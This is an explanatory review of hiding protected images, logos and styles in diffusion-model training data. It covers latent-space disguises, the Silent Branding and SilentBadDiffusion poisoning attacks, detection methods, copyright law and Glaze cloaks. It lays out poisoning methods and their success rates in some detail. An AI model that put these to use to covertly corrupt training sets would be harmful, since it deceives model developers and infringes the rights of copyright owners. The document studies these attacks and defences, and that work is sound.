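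The *Starry Night* experiment shows that a style can be hidden without using any of the artist's compositions. The maker can apply style transfer to one of their own photographs to produce both the protected image and the base. The model then learns a program's imitation of the artist's style, taken in these experiments from a single painting. Such an imitation can reproduce colours and brushwork, but it is unlikely to capture how the artist draws figures or arranges a scene. All the style tests hid these imitations, so they don't show how well a disguise would work on an artist's own pictures.

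## Whether disguises still work in ordinary training

Textual inversion changes only a single word vector, so it can show what a disguise's latent contains but not what happens when training changes the model itself or mixes disguises with ordinary pictures. Lu and colleagues ran one small test of each.

In principle, a disguise should still work when the denoiser's weights change. Retraining every layer of a classifier weakened Shafahi and colleagues' attack, but retraining can't teach a denoiser to tell a disguise from the original, because the denoiser receives only latents. By the same reasoning, a disguise should affect training no more than an undisguised copy would, and a large training set can dilute the effect of either.

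### DreamBooth

For the DreamBooth test, Lu and colleagues took five pictures from the collection that Ruiz and colleagues published with DreamBooth and treated them as protected. For each base image, they used a noisy copy of the picture to be hidden. They set α to 1,000, ran the calculation for 10,000 rounds, and trained on the disguises alone. The personalised models then generated images of the subjects of the protected pictures.

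They also checked that this training did not damage the model. They prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 for "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse on Mars" before and after training it on the disguise of a dog, and the six pictures they compared showed no loss of quality. A prompt for a different dog would have been a harder and more informative test, because DreamBooth can make a model lose its ability to generate other members of the subject's class.

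The noisy base images are a bigger weakness, because a noisy copy can still show its subject and a model can learn from what remains. Lu and colleagues discuss work by Daras, Dimakis and Daskalakis (2024) on training latent diffusion models with noisy images. Lu and colleagues trained on the base images alone as a control for textual inversion but report no such control for DreamBooth, so some of the success may come from what was still visible through the noise. The test also doesn't show whether DreamBooth would learn sunflowers from a picture that looks like a house.

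Lu and colleagues did not test LoRA. It also leaves the encoder unchanged, so the same reasoning applies, but nobody appears to have checked.

### A hidden letter among 1,000 faces

In DreamBooth, the training set consisted entirely of disguises. For the mixed test, Lu and colleagues used celebrity portraits from CelebA-HQ. They added a red letter "A" to five portraits and computed a disguise of each that looked like a portrait without the letter. They mixed 20 copies of each disguise with 1,000 clean portraits, so disguises made up one eleventh of the set. They then took a model that could already generate such faces and trained it further on the mixture. Three of the 20 new faces they generated with it showed the letter.

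This is better evidence than the DreamBooth result in one respect. A face generator would not normally put a red "A" on a portrait, so the letter almost certainly came from the disguises. It also could not have come from a prompt, because the model did not use prompts.

The letter appeared in three of 20 pictures, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. A model that reproduced the proportions of its training set would show the letter in about two of 20, so the result is consistent with the model treating the disguised images like undisguised copies. Lu and colleagues did not test this directly by training on the same mixture with the letter visible. The amount of training is also unclear, because they give it as 200 "DDIM steps", and DDIM is a procedure for generating pictures, not for training models.

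The copies of the disguises probably helped a great deal. Exact duplicates are easy to find, and a developer who removed them would leave five disguises among 1,005 images, or about one in 200. Lu and colleagues say that how many disguises large-scale training would require is an open question.

The experiments also didn't use ordinary captions. The face model was trained without any, and textual inversion and DreamBooth link pictures to a placeholder or a rare string that no other picture uses. In ordinary text-to-image training, a disguise that looks like a bottle would probably have a caption about a bottle, and the many pictures of real bottles would counteract its effect on the model. Training programs may also crop and resize pictures, but Lu and colleagues tested only mirroring.

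### Repeat tests and other encoders

Xu and colleagues later reran the style experiment with the original code, again using only textual inversion. Besides the failure with heavily blurred bases, they found that the disguise failed when the protected image was a *Starry Night*-style picture with a much simpler layout, a glowing moon on a blue sky. So success depends on the protected image as well as the base. The rerun isn't an independent replication, because all five of the original paper's authors also worked on it.

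No published test appears to train a model on disguises computed for an encoder other than its own. Lu and colleagues made their main disguises with an older model's encoder and used Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the astronaut check. They do not name the encoder behind the disguises in their DreamBooth experiment, so it is unclear whether that experiment qualifies.

Research on related attacks suggests that a change of encoder would matter. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) describes attacks that shift an image's latent to remove or forge a watermark. They worked best when the attacker had the same encoder as the watermark checker, less well with another encoder of the same design, and worst with an unrelated one. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports an attack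 that transferred well between the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. However, that attack only had to mislead detectors that use an autoencoder to recognise AI-generated pictures, whereas a disguise has to reach one particular latent.

The closest evidence on larger mixtures comes from tests of Nightshade, a tool that alters images so that a model learns to draw the wrong thing for a given word. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) tested it by further training a diffusion model on 10,000 web images, some of them altered. The attack succeeded with Stable Diffusion's standard autoencoder even when the proportion of altered images was low, but it failed with a hardened autoencoder. Disguises could plausibly work in such a mixture too, but getting a model to reproduce a particular symbol, picture or style is harder than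 getting it to draw the wrong thing for a word.

### Logos that remain visible

A person who wants a model to reproduce a logo can also leave the logo visible in the training pictures and rely on people not noticing it. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, exploit a model's tendency to learn things that recur in its training pictures even if no caption mentions them. They first trained SDXL on pictures of the same toy in many places and styles, with captions that left the toy out. When they asked the model for "a cozy campfire scene", the toy appeared in the picture.

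For the attack, Jang and colleagues used an image generator to repaint a small area of each training picture so that a logo appeared there in a matching style, for example as a print on a backpack. They left the captions unchanged. People who reviewed a mixture of 25 altered and 25 original pictures flagged few of the altered ones, even though the instructions warned them about manipulation. However, the researchers had favoured busy pictures and dropped those in which the logo looked unnatural, such as pictures of smooth snowfields.

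In a test with eight invented logos and 3,000 pictures from the image generator Midjourney, the trained model put the logo into 45% of its outputs when every training picture contained it. The rate fell to about 26% when half of the training pictures contained the logo and to about 11% when a quarter did. All three shares of training pictures are much larger than the one eleventh in the face test.

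Captions made a large difference. Jang and colleagues added the phrase "4K, high quality" only to the captions of altered pictures. With 5% of the pictures altered, the logo appeared in 45.5% of the outputs for prompts containing that phrase. A disguise might also work better if few clean pictures shared its caption, but Lu and colleagues did not try this.

The method works without knowledge of the encoder, because any encoder that preserves visible detail will preserve the logo. Its success rates on the Midjourney pictures were 28% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 45% for SDXL and 24% for the newer FLUX. However, anyone who knows the logo can search for it. GPT-4o, an AI model that can inspect images, mostly missed the logos when given one picture at a time, but often detected the repetition when given several together.

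Jang and colleagues also explain why they did not use feature matching, the method used in Nightshade and by Lu and colleagues. When they altered pictures of dogs to match the features of a single cat picture, the model drew that cat whatever scene they asked for. When they used many different cats, the effect weakened or picture quality fell. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem because the images they hid together always shared a letter, a subject or a style.

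### A picture divided among many images

Lu and colleagues left open whether someone could cut up a protected image and hide the parts in several disguises. In *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe a method, SilentBadDiffusion, that spreads out the parts without disguising them. It divides a picture into about five elements, such as a creature's ears or tail, and places each in new scenes with captions. Training links each element to the caption phrase that describes it, and a prompt that combines all the phrases leads the model to reassemble the picture. Wang and colleagues imagine a copyright owner who plants such images to sue the company that trains on them.

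Every element of the work is visible in at least one training image, but no single image shows the whole work. Wang and colleagues used a copy-detection network to score how similar the planted images were to the original, and counted any score above 0.5 as a copy. The most similar planted image scored about 0.44 on average.

They also measured how the effect weakens as the training set grows, which Lu and colleagues did not do for disguises. They planted an average of 118 images per target and tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the combined prompt:

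| Outputs that count as copies | Clean images | Share of planted images |
|---|---|---|
| 25.2% | 5,000 | 2.3% |
| 15.7% | 10,000 | 1.2% |
| 4.6% | 30,000 | 0.4% |
| 1.1% | 60,000 | 0.2% |

One copy in about 90 attempts might be enough for a lawsuit, but it would be of little use to someone who wants a model that reliably reproduces a protected work. With only six planted images among 10,000 clean ones, the attack failed completely. These figures don't apply directly to disguises, since each disguise can hold a whole picture. But they suggest that a result from a training set of 1,100 images, one eleventh of them disguises, is weak evidence of what would happen in a set of hundreds of millions.

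More capable models were easier to attack. When planted images made up 10% of the training set and the targets came from Midjourney, the copy rate rose from 18% for Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 48% for version 1.4. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the later versions being better at combining several elements in one picture.

### Repeat tests and a defence

Unlike disguises, SilentBadDiffusion has had tests by researchers outside the original team. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, reran it to improve it, and Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CopyrightShield*, reran it to defend against it. The copy rates with 10% planted images differ widely:

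| | Pokémon pictures | Midjourney pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 32.9% | 47.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | 65.0% | 51.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | 14.6% | 29.8% |

The two later papers share three authors, yet their results for Pokémon differ by more than a factor of four. The choice of target pictures and clean images probably explains part of the variation. All three papers found that the attack works, but none of their rates reliably predicts the result of another training run.

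Yang and colleagues made the attack stronger by putting several elements into each planted image. With 59 planted images and 500 clean ones, the copy rate rose from 15% to 84%. The planted images also looked more like the original, sometimes enough to count as copies themselves. A version that kept only the fine detail of the elements reduced this likeness. With six planted images, it reached a copy rate of about 13%, while the original attack again failed.

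CopyrightShield starts from an infringing output and estimates how much each training image contributed to it, concentrating on the regions that hold the suspicious elements. It then retrains the model with a penalty that discourages it from learning the flagged images. When 10% of the training images were planted, it found 57% to 60% of the planted ones, and 77% to 88% of the images it flagged were planted. Its average F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.665 out of 1.

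The retraining reduced the copy rate by an average of 56.7% and roughly doubled the training needed before the first copy appeared. For Pokémon, the model still produced copies 30.5% of the time, down from 65.0%. Guo and colleagues tested the defence only against SilentBadDiffusion on the first generation of Stable Diffusion. The defence relies partly on training images visibly resembling the infringing output, and well-disguised images would not.

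## Detecting disguised images and deciding whether they count as access to the original

A disguised image can escape any check that relies on visible likeness, but anyone with the same encoder can compute its latent. Lu and colleagues propose two checks that use latents. One compares the latents of training images with that of a known protected image. The other decodes a suspect image's latent to see what picture comes out.

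### Searching a training set by latent

An owner who suspects that someone has hidden a particular image in a training set can search for it in three steps:

1. Encode the protected image x_c.
2. Encode every image x in the training set.
3. Flag every x whose latent is close enough to the protected one, that is, D₂(Enc(x_c), Enc(x)) ≤ γ₂.

Lu and colleagues used the same threshold, γ₂, when they made the disguises. The model learned the hidden material from disguises that met this threshold, so it is a reasonable guide to how close a suspicious image has to be. The search is practical for large collections because the program encodes each training image only once and can then compare it with any number of protected works. At two bytes per number, the latents of 400 million images would take up about 13 terabytes.

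Lu and colleagues tried the search on their disguises mixed with the base images, and again on the disguises mixed with 100 ordinary photographs. It made no errors for symbols, pictures or styles. It unsurprisingly found every disguise, since the program that made them had pushed their latents towards this same threshold. The more informative result is that no other image came as close. The plain bottle photographs were a fairly demanding comparison because they differ from the protected images only in the letter.

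However, the search needs the exact image that the maker of the disguise used, which the owner of a painting like *Sunflowers* would have but the owner of a logo would not. In the symbol experiment, the protected image was a composite of bottle and letter, which in a real case might exist only on the maker's computer. The logo alone has a very different latent from the composite. The hidden styles have the same problem, because their protected images were new scenes that a program had repainted. The perfect result therefore applies most directly to whole pictures. Even then, a maker could hide a mirrored or cropped copy, which the owner would have to search for separately.

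### Decoding a suspect image

Two unrelated images could have similar latents by chance, so Lu and colleagues treat the images the search flags as mere suspects. To confirm a suspect, they pass it through the encoder and then the decoder and look at the result.

An ordinary photograph comes back almost unchanged. A disguise has nearly the same latent as the protected image, so the decoder returns something close to the protected image:

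Dec(Enc(x_d)) ≈ Dec(Enc(x_c)) ≈ x_c

A bottle therefore comes back with a letter on it, and a sketch of a house comes back as sunflowers. Lu and colleagues show nine examples, three of each kind of disguise, and the hidden material appears in all of them.

This check doesn't require the original. A logo's owner who could never have found the disguised image by comparing latents can recognise the logo in the decoded image. A picture is also easier to show to a judge than a distance between two latents. But somebody has to look at every decoded image, and they have to use the right autoencoder, because another one might return the bottle instead of the logo.

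### A test that needs no original

Looking at millions of decoded images is impractical, so Lu and colleagues also measure how much an image changes when it passes through the autoencoder. They call this the reconstruction loss:

L_rec(x) = D₁(Dec(Enc(x)), x)

D₁ is the same measure of visual difference used to make the disguises. The test flags an image if its loss is at or above a threshold, ζ. Each kind of disguise has its own ζ, equal to the lowest loss among disguises of that kind.

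| | Symbol | Picture | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguises tested | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Average loss of the disguises | 0.0856 | 0.1632 | 0.2667 |
| Threshold ζ | 0.0703 | 0.1412 | 0.2506 |
| Average loss of the base images | 0.0502 | 0.0256 | 0.0551 |
| Base images wrongly flagged | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Average loss of 100 clean photographs | 0.0655 | 0.0655 | 0.0655 |
| Clean photographs wrongly flagged | 42 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
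| Chance that a disguise has a higher loss than a clean photograph | 75.5% | 99.3% | 100% |

Symbols are the hardest to detect because little of the picture changes. The bottle and its background come out much the same, and only the area around the letter differs. D₁ measures the difference over the whole picture, so the average loss for these disguises is only slightly higher than for ordinary photographs. Comparing the two pictures region by region might reveal a small symbol more reliably, but Lu and colleagues do not report trying this.

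Ordinary photographs also lose some detail in the autoencoder. The two-pixel encoder from earlier, which keeps only the average, shows how this can cause a false alarm. Its decoder can do no better than give both pixels the average brightness. The disguise (0.65, 0.25) then comes back as (0.45, 0.45), close to the protected image, (0.4, 0.4). The ordinary base image (0.9, 0.5) comes back as (0.7, 0.7). Each pixel changes by 0.2 in both cases, so the two images have the same reconstruction loss. A large loss shows that the autoencoder changed the image, but only the decoded picture shows whether it changed into someone's work. For the same reason, the test might flag artworks that carry a cloak.

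The thresholds may make the test look better than it is. Each ζ equals the lowest loss among the tested disguises, so the test could not miss any of them, and Lu and colleagues did not try it on new ones. The test used only ten disguises, so the lowest loss could easily differ in another batch.

An auditor also wouldn't know what kind of material to look for. The figures in the table imply that the threshold for pictures would have missed all four symbol disguises, and the threshold for styles would have missed all three picture disguises. To catch every kind, the auditor would have to use the lowest threshold, which also flags 42% of ordinary photographs. Even a threshold that flagged none of 100 ordinary photographs could have a true false-alarm rate of about 3%, or 12 million images in a collection of 400 million. The test can narrow a search, but the auditor would still have to run the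 decoder check afterwards.

This detection method is difficult to evade. When Lu and colleagues added a penalty for any difference between a disguised image and its decoded version, textual inversion no longer learned the hidden symbol.

### Examining the trained model instead

All of these checks need the training images, which a developer may have deleted or may refuse to share. Wu, Hua and colleagues, in *CGI-DM*, examine the trained model instead. Their method compares a model before and after personalisation to find out whether a particular image was in the training set:

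1. It covers half of the image with a pattern of small squares.
2. It adds noise to the incomplete image and asks both models to predict that noise.
3. It changes the image slightly so that the personalised model predicts better relative to the original model.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, by default 1,000 times, with new noise and a new time step each time.
5. It measures how similar the result is to the complete image.

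The quantity it increases in step 3 is

E[‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² − ‖ε − ε_θ′(x_t, t)‖²]

where x_t is the noisy image, θ stands for the original model's weights and θ′ for those of the personalised model. For latent diffusion models, the method does the same with latents. If the personalised model trained on the image, it has partly memorised it, and increasing this quantity tends to restore the missing parts. If it did not, the changes usually lead elsewhere.

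Wu and colleagues tested the method on works by 20 artists and photographs of 30 objects. They personalised Stable Diffusion 1.4 on half of the images for each artist or object and kept the other half as a comparison, so guessing would be right about half of the time. They compared CGI-DM with three simpler methods that generate 100 pictures for each image in question and look for a close match. The table gives the share of images that each method classified correctly, with DINO, a network that compares pictures, measuring similarity:

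| | Artists, DreamBooth | Artists, LoRA | Objects, DreamBooth | Objects, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating from the training prompt | 70% | 66% | 71% | 69% |
| Filling in a missing half | 71% | 59% | 71% | 64% |
| Redrawing the image | 86% | 73% | 77% | 75% |
| CGI-DM | 95% | 80% | 85% | 79% |

CGI-DM did best throughout, but it was wrong about one time in five with LoRA, the most common method of personalisation. That is a high error rate for evidence in court. Wu and colleagues also chose the thresholds that worked best on their test images, so accuracy on new images could be lower.

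The method was fairly robust in other ways. In a smaller test with five artists, its accuracy stayed between 90% and 96% for training sets of five to 50 images. Strong random alterations to the training pictures reduced accuracy from 96% to 85%. But the method needs the weights of both models. If a company offers its model only as an online service, an owner can't get that model's weights without a court order. Wu and colleagues also removed near-duplicates from the artists' works, so the test doesn't show whether the method can tell an original from a very similar picture.

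They did not test the method on disguises. In principle, it should also restore the original from a model trained on disguises, even though the original was never visible in the training set. The method might then help an owner who has the original but can't inspect the training data.

### What a copyright owner has to prove

The technical checks can show that a training image contains another picture's latent, but whether that makes anyone liable is a legal question. In the United States, an owner has to prove that they hold a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025).

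People seldom see copying happen, so courts usually infer it from similarity between the two works and from access, meaning that the defendant had a reasonable chance to see or obtain the original. To infringe, the copy must also be substantially similar to the protected parts of the original, though it need not be exact.

Lu and colleagues treat access as a separate requirement and regard finding a work in the training set as the natural way to prove it. Strictly, access is evidence of copying, and an owner can prove copying in other ways, such as with files from the defendant's computer. A disguise therefore makes copying harder to prove without making it lawful.

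Their example is *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a case that artists brought in January 2023 over the image generator Stable Diffusion. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen had searched for her work on a website that lets people look through LAION-5B, a collection of captioned web images used in training. The judge relied on the results when he found it plausible that the training data contained her registered online works, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Andersen v Stability AI Ltd* (2023). A search like this would probably miss a disguised image, because the image looks like something else. But the judge's finding only let the claim go ahead. To win, the artists still have to prove what happened, and they can demand documents and data from the companies.

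The artists had less evidence of copying in the pictures that Stable Diffusion generates. According to Fenwick's *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*, they conceded that none was likely to closely match a particular training image. That made it more important for them to argue that the model itself contains copies.

### Whether a disguise is itself a copy

Under US copyright law, a copy does not have to be visible, as long as people can perceive or reproduce the work from it "with the aid of a machine or device". The U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of a JPEG file, which stores a photograph as numbers that describe overlapping waves. Nobody can see the photograph in the numbers, but a computer can display it.

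The Office applies the same reasoning to a model's weights. If a model produces a near copy of a training image from a prompt that doesn't describe it in detail, the image must be in the weights in some form, and copying the weights could infringe. But if a model has not retained a substantial amount of protected material, copying its weights does not infringe, even if the developer copied the work during training.

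Courts have ruled differently on claims that a model's weights themselves infringe copyright. In 2023, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case authors brought over Meta's language models, called it "nonsensical" to claim that the models were themselves infringing versions of the books. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the models could produce copies. In *Andersen*, the judge let a similar claim proceed in August 2024. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v Stability* (2024), he held that works could be in Stable Diffusion as mathematical representations and that this did not bar the claim at that stage. He distinguished the two cases by what the plaintiffs had alleged about each model, and the U.S. Copyright Office agrees with that distinction.

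None of these decisions concerns a disguised image, but their reasoning could extend to one. A disguise is a stable file, and a public autoencoder turns it into a recognisable version of the protected image. The same autoencoder returns the plain bottle photograph without a letter, so the letter must come from the disguise. On this argument, the disguise is already a copy under existing law if the decoded picture is similar enough to the original. A court could still disagree, for example because people normally view image files rather than pass them through this particular pair of networks.

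The maker of a disguised image is in a weaker position, whatever a court decides about the disguise, because computing it requires a copy of the protected image. The U.S. Copyright Office considers that downloading works, moving them between storage devices, converting them to other formats and making modified versions for a training set all clearly involve the owner's right to control reproduction. Someone who downloads an illustration, computes a disguise and then deletes the illustration has still copied it, and would need a licence or a defence.

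Whether the disguise counts as a copy of the original matters when a company collects it from the web unknowingly. US law generally holds people liable for copying even if they didn't know they were doing it, although a court can then reduce some kinds of damages. If the disguise is a copy, the company copied the protected work when it downloaded the file. Otherwise, the company may have done nothing wrong until its model reproduced the work.

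When one person disguises the images, another trains the model and a third uses it to produce an infringing picture, the copyright owner may want to hold the first two responsible for what the third did. In *Andersen*, the judge allowed a claim that Stability AI had induced its users to infringe. He left for later the question of whether Stable Diffusion reproduces training images by design or because of a glitch (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2024). Someone who had deliberately trained a model on disguised images would find it hard to argue that it reproduced the originals because of a glitch.

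In March 2026, the Supreme Court limited this kind of indirect liability in a case about internet providers. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the image-generation company Midjourney has used the ruling to try to narrow a lawsuit by film studios. The studios reply that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement.

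### The proposal to count a latent match as "acknowledgment"

Lu and colleagues propose broadening the idea of access so that any training image whose latent is similar to that of a copyrighted image counts as having an "acknowledgment" of it, even if the two look different. An auditor could then use the latent search to measure indirect access.

The proposal usefully focuses on what the model receives. The denoiser never receives pixels, so it makes little sense to investigate only pixels. The measurement is also repeatable, since two auditors with the same encoder and files will get the same distance.

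But the result depends on the encoder, so the same file could count as acknowledging a painting when one company trains on it and not when another does. The definition would work better if it applied to a training run instead of a file. It would then cover an image only if that run's encoder gave it a latent close to the protected work's.

The definition also needs a threshold, γ₂, and the experiments do not provide a general one. With the values Lu and colleagues used, an image at a distance of 0.30 from a protected image would count as a disguised symbol but not as a disguised picture.

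Accidental matches are a more fundamental problem. Copyright law allows two people to create similar works independently. Two tourists who photograph the Taj Mahal from the same spot may take pictures with similar latents, but that doesn't show that either copied the other. Courts ask about access partly to separate copying from coincidence, and a rule that infers access from similarity alone would remove that safeguard. Lu and colleagues added the decoder check to their detection method because of the risk of chance matches, but their definition of acknowledgment mentions only the latent.

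Detection could also have used the visual difference between the images, because matching latents are better evidence of copying when the images look different. Two images that look alike can be expected to have matching latents. If they look completely different, a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because making such an image normally takes a long calculation. A picture of a bottle whose latent decodes to a particular painting is therefore strong evidence that someone had the painting and used it.

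Even then, it would be evidence mainly against the maker. A company that collected the file by accident never had the painting, and acknowledgment does not distinguish that company from the maker. A court would still have to decide what the company knew, if that affects the claim or the damages.

The definition also leaves out some cases in which the trainer clearly had access to protected material. A small logo on a backpack hardly affects the latent of the whole picture, so a training set full of visible logos might contain no image that matches the logo's own latent. If someone divided a work among many training images, none of them would match the work's latent either.

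A latent also records things that copyright does not protect, such as colours, layout and the choice of subject, so a close match could come mostly from these. Acknowledgment could help prove that someone used a work, but the owner would still have to show that the defendant took original expression.

### Training and fair use in 2025 and 2026

Even proven copying may be lawful, because US law allows some unlicensed copying as fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied and how the use affects the market for the work.

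Lu and colleagues expect that acknowledgment would not change the outcome of a fair use dispute. They assume that reproducing a copyrighted work is not fair use when the trainer had direct access to it. They argue that a disguise makes it appear that nobody used the work, so the question of fair use doesn't come up until an investigation reveals the hidden image. Their assumption is too simple, because fair use is a defence to what would otherwise be infringement. A court has to look at the facts and can't rule out fair use just because someone has copied a work.

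In the first American decisions on generative AI, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judges ruled in June 2025 that training language models on the books in question was fair use. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each ruling addressed a particular use and the evidence in that case. In *Bartz*, for instance, the judge considered training separately from Anthropic's library of pirated books. Neither case was about a model that reproduced whole books for its users, so the rulings would give little help to a person who hides an illustration so that a model will reproduce it.

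On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled the other way in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, which Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross, a start-up, had built a legal search tool using headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court decisions. The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that the use was not fair because Ross wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used them for a very similar purpose.

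This case is partly comparable to training on disguised images. Ross used material derived from the headnotes, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, which describes the decision as the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The extra step between the original and the training data did not protect the company. The comparison is limited, however, because a disguised image doesn't visibly resemble its original, and because the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

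Federal officials also disagree. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that some training could be fair use and some could not, and that courts should consider whether AI-generated works flood the market for the kind of work the model trained on. The Office admitted that this was "uncharted territory". The legal weight of its report is uncertain. According to Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*, the Office released an unusual pre-publication version less than a day before its head, Shira Perlmutter, was dismissed. In 2026, the Justice Department argued in the *New York Times* case against OpenAI that AI training is fair use, a position that Mike Masnick supports in Techdirt's *fair use* coverage.

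*Andersen* remains the most relevant case for image generators. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the judge has moved the next major hearing to September 29, 2027, and has not set a trial date. The copyright claims against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway are all still pending. The rulings so far show only which arguments the artists may pursue.

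Congress could settle some of these questions first. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) describes the law on training as unsettled and lists several proposed bills. One of them, the TRAIN Act, would help copyright owners find out whether a developer had used their work. But if the developer's records contained only disguised images, the owner would also need the encoder and the checks described above.

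### Why style is a separate question

Copyright does not protect an artist's style as such. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1*, from July 2024, explains that the law protects the expression in a particular work, not general ideas or methods. A style is also hard to define separately from the works that show it. Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Office that later artists should remain free to build on existing styles.

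Many artists told the Office that this leaves them vulnerable, because a model can imitate them much faster than a human could. One reported that the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan in November 2023 was an AI-generated imitation. The Office took the problem seriously, but it recommended against covering style in the new federal right it proposed for people's voices and likenesses. It said it might reconsider if existing laws prove inadequate.

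An imitator who passes pictures off as an artist's own may violate the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, or rules against unfair competition. State laws that protect a person's identity may apply if a style is closely associated with one performer. Copyright can also apply if a picture "in the style of" an artist copies protected parts of a particular work. The U.S. Copyright Office adds that training on an artist's own works to imitate their style may sometimes support an infringement claim. In its later report, the Office argues that imitating a style can harm the artist's market, which would count against fair use even though the style itself is unprotected.

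This makes disguised styles legally different from disguised pictures. If someone used style transfer to hide a living artist's style, a latent match would identify a picture the artist never made, which might not be substantially similar to any of their works. The artist's best copyright claim might then concern the painting that the disguise's maker copied to extract the style, but that painting appears in neither the disguise nor its latent.

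## Cloaks that make the model misread an artwork

A cloak exchanges the roles of the two images in the objective that Lu and colleagues use for disguises:

cloak = argmin over x of α·D₁(x_c, x) + D₂(Enc(y), Enc(x))

where x_c is the artwork and y is some other picture, the target image. D₁ now keeps the result looking like the artwork, and D₂ pulls its latent towards the target's.

Cloaks use the same calculation as disguises, but their changes must be harder to see. Nobody compares a disguise with its base image, so a smudge on a bottle does little harm if it doesn't reveal the letter, but an artist will notice a smudge on their own painting. Most cloaks therefore replace the weight α with a perturbation budget. A cloak can match the target's latent less closely than a disguise must, because it only has to move the artwork's latent far enough to spoil the imitation.

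The two-pixel encoder that keeps only the average shows how little a cloak can do when each pixel may change only slightly. Suppose the artwork is the grey picture (0.4, 0.4), the target's latent is 0.7, and no pixel may change by more than 16 of the 255 brightness steps, or about 0.063. The best cloaked picture is (0.463, 0.463), which moves the latent only a fifth of the way to the target's. A real encoder responds much more strongly to certain fine patterns, so a cloak can move the latent further within the same limit. Designers of cloaks still disagree about how best to use the small changes the limit allows.

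### How Glaze computes a cloak

Shan and colleagues first tried cloaks designed to defeat face recognition, but these failed to prevent style imitation even when the changes were highly visible. A face recognition network mainly keeps what identifies a person, but an image generator's encoder has to keep objects, positions, colours and style. A cloak that targets all of these uses much of its permitted change on features separate from the artist's style, such as the position of a tree.

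Nobody has a mathematical definition of style that would let a program pick out the right features. Glaze instead makes a second picture that differs from the artwork mainly in style and uses it as the target image. The disguised styles also relied on pairs of pictures showing one scene in two styles.

1. **Choosing a target style.** Glaze starts from a list of candidates, in the original tests 1,119 styles taken from WikiArt, a collection of labelled paintings. It encodes a few pictures in each style and averages the results, then does the same for the artist's own work. It ranks the candidates by their distance from the artist's average, keeps those between the 50th and 75th percentiles, and picks one of them at random.
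2. **Making the copy.** A style-transfer model, in the tests Stable Diffusion itself, redraws the artwork in the target style.
3. **Matching the features.** The program looks for a small change to the original artwork that gives it nearly the same encoded features as the copy.

The percentile rule leaves about 280 of the 1,119 styles. The lower limit matters because a nearby style might make no visible difference. If a model learns to associate an Impressionist's work with Fauvism, its imitations may still look right to most people. Shan and colleagues do not explain the upper limit. They advise artists to use the same target style for all their work, so that every cloaked picture shifts the model in the same direction.

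The third step solves

min over δ of Dist(Enc(x_c + δ), Enc(Ω(x_c, T))), subject to |δ| < p

- δ is the cloak, the change that Glaze adds to the artwork x_c.
- T is the target style, and Ω(x_c, T) is the copy of the artwork in that style.
- Dist is the distance between the two sets of encoded features.
- |δ| is the visible size of the change, and p is the budget.

Glaze measures visible change with LPIPS, which compares two pictures using a trained network and is meant to follow human judgments of how different they look. In practice, the program minimises

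‖Enc(Ω(x_c, T)) − Enc(x_c + δ)‖² + α·max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

The second term is zero until the change exceeds p, so the program can alter the image by up to p without penalty, whereas the objective for disguises penalizes every visible change. The original version ran 500 steps per artwork, which took 1.2 minutes on a graphics processor or 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

### The 2023 tests of Glaze

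Shan and colleagues imitated four living artists, using 26 to 34 private works supplied by each, and 195 historical artists, using 30 works by each. For each artist, they trained a generator on 80% of the works, with captions that ended with the artist's name, and then generated new pictures from the captions of the remaining works.

Artists judged the results for 13 of these imitated artists. They saw four imitations beside four originals and rated the protection on a five-point scale, where the top two ratings counted as success. The second measure used CLIP, an image-recognition model, to classify each imitation by genre. The protection counted as successful if the artist's real genre was not among CLIP's top three predictions.

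| Generator and artists | Artists judged protected, without Glaze | With Glaze | Genre changed, without Glaze | With Glaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, living | 4.6% | 94.3% | 2.4% | 96.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, historical | 4.2% | 93.3% | 1.3% | 96.0% |
| DALL·E-mega, living | 31.9% | 97.4% | 6.4% | 97.4% |
| DALL·E-mega, historical | 29.8% | 96.8% | 5.8% | 97.1% |

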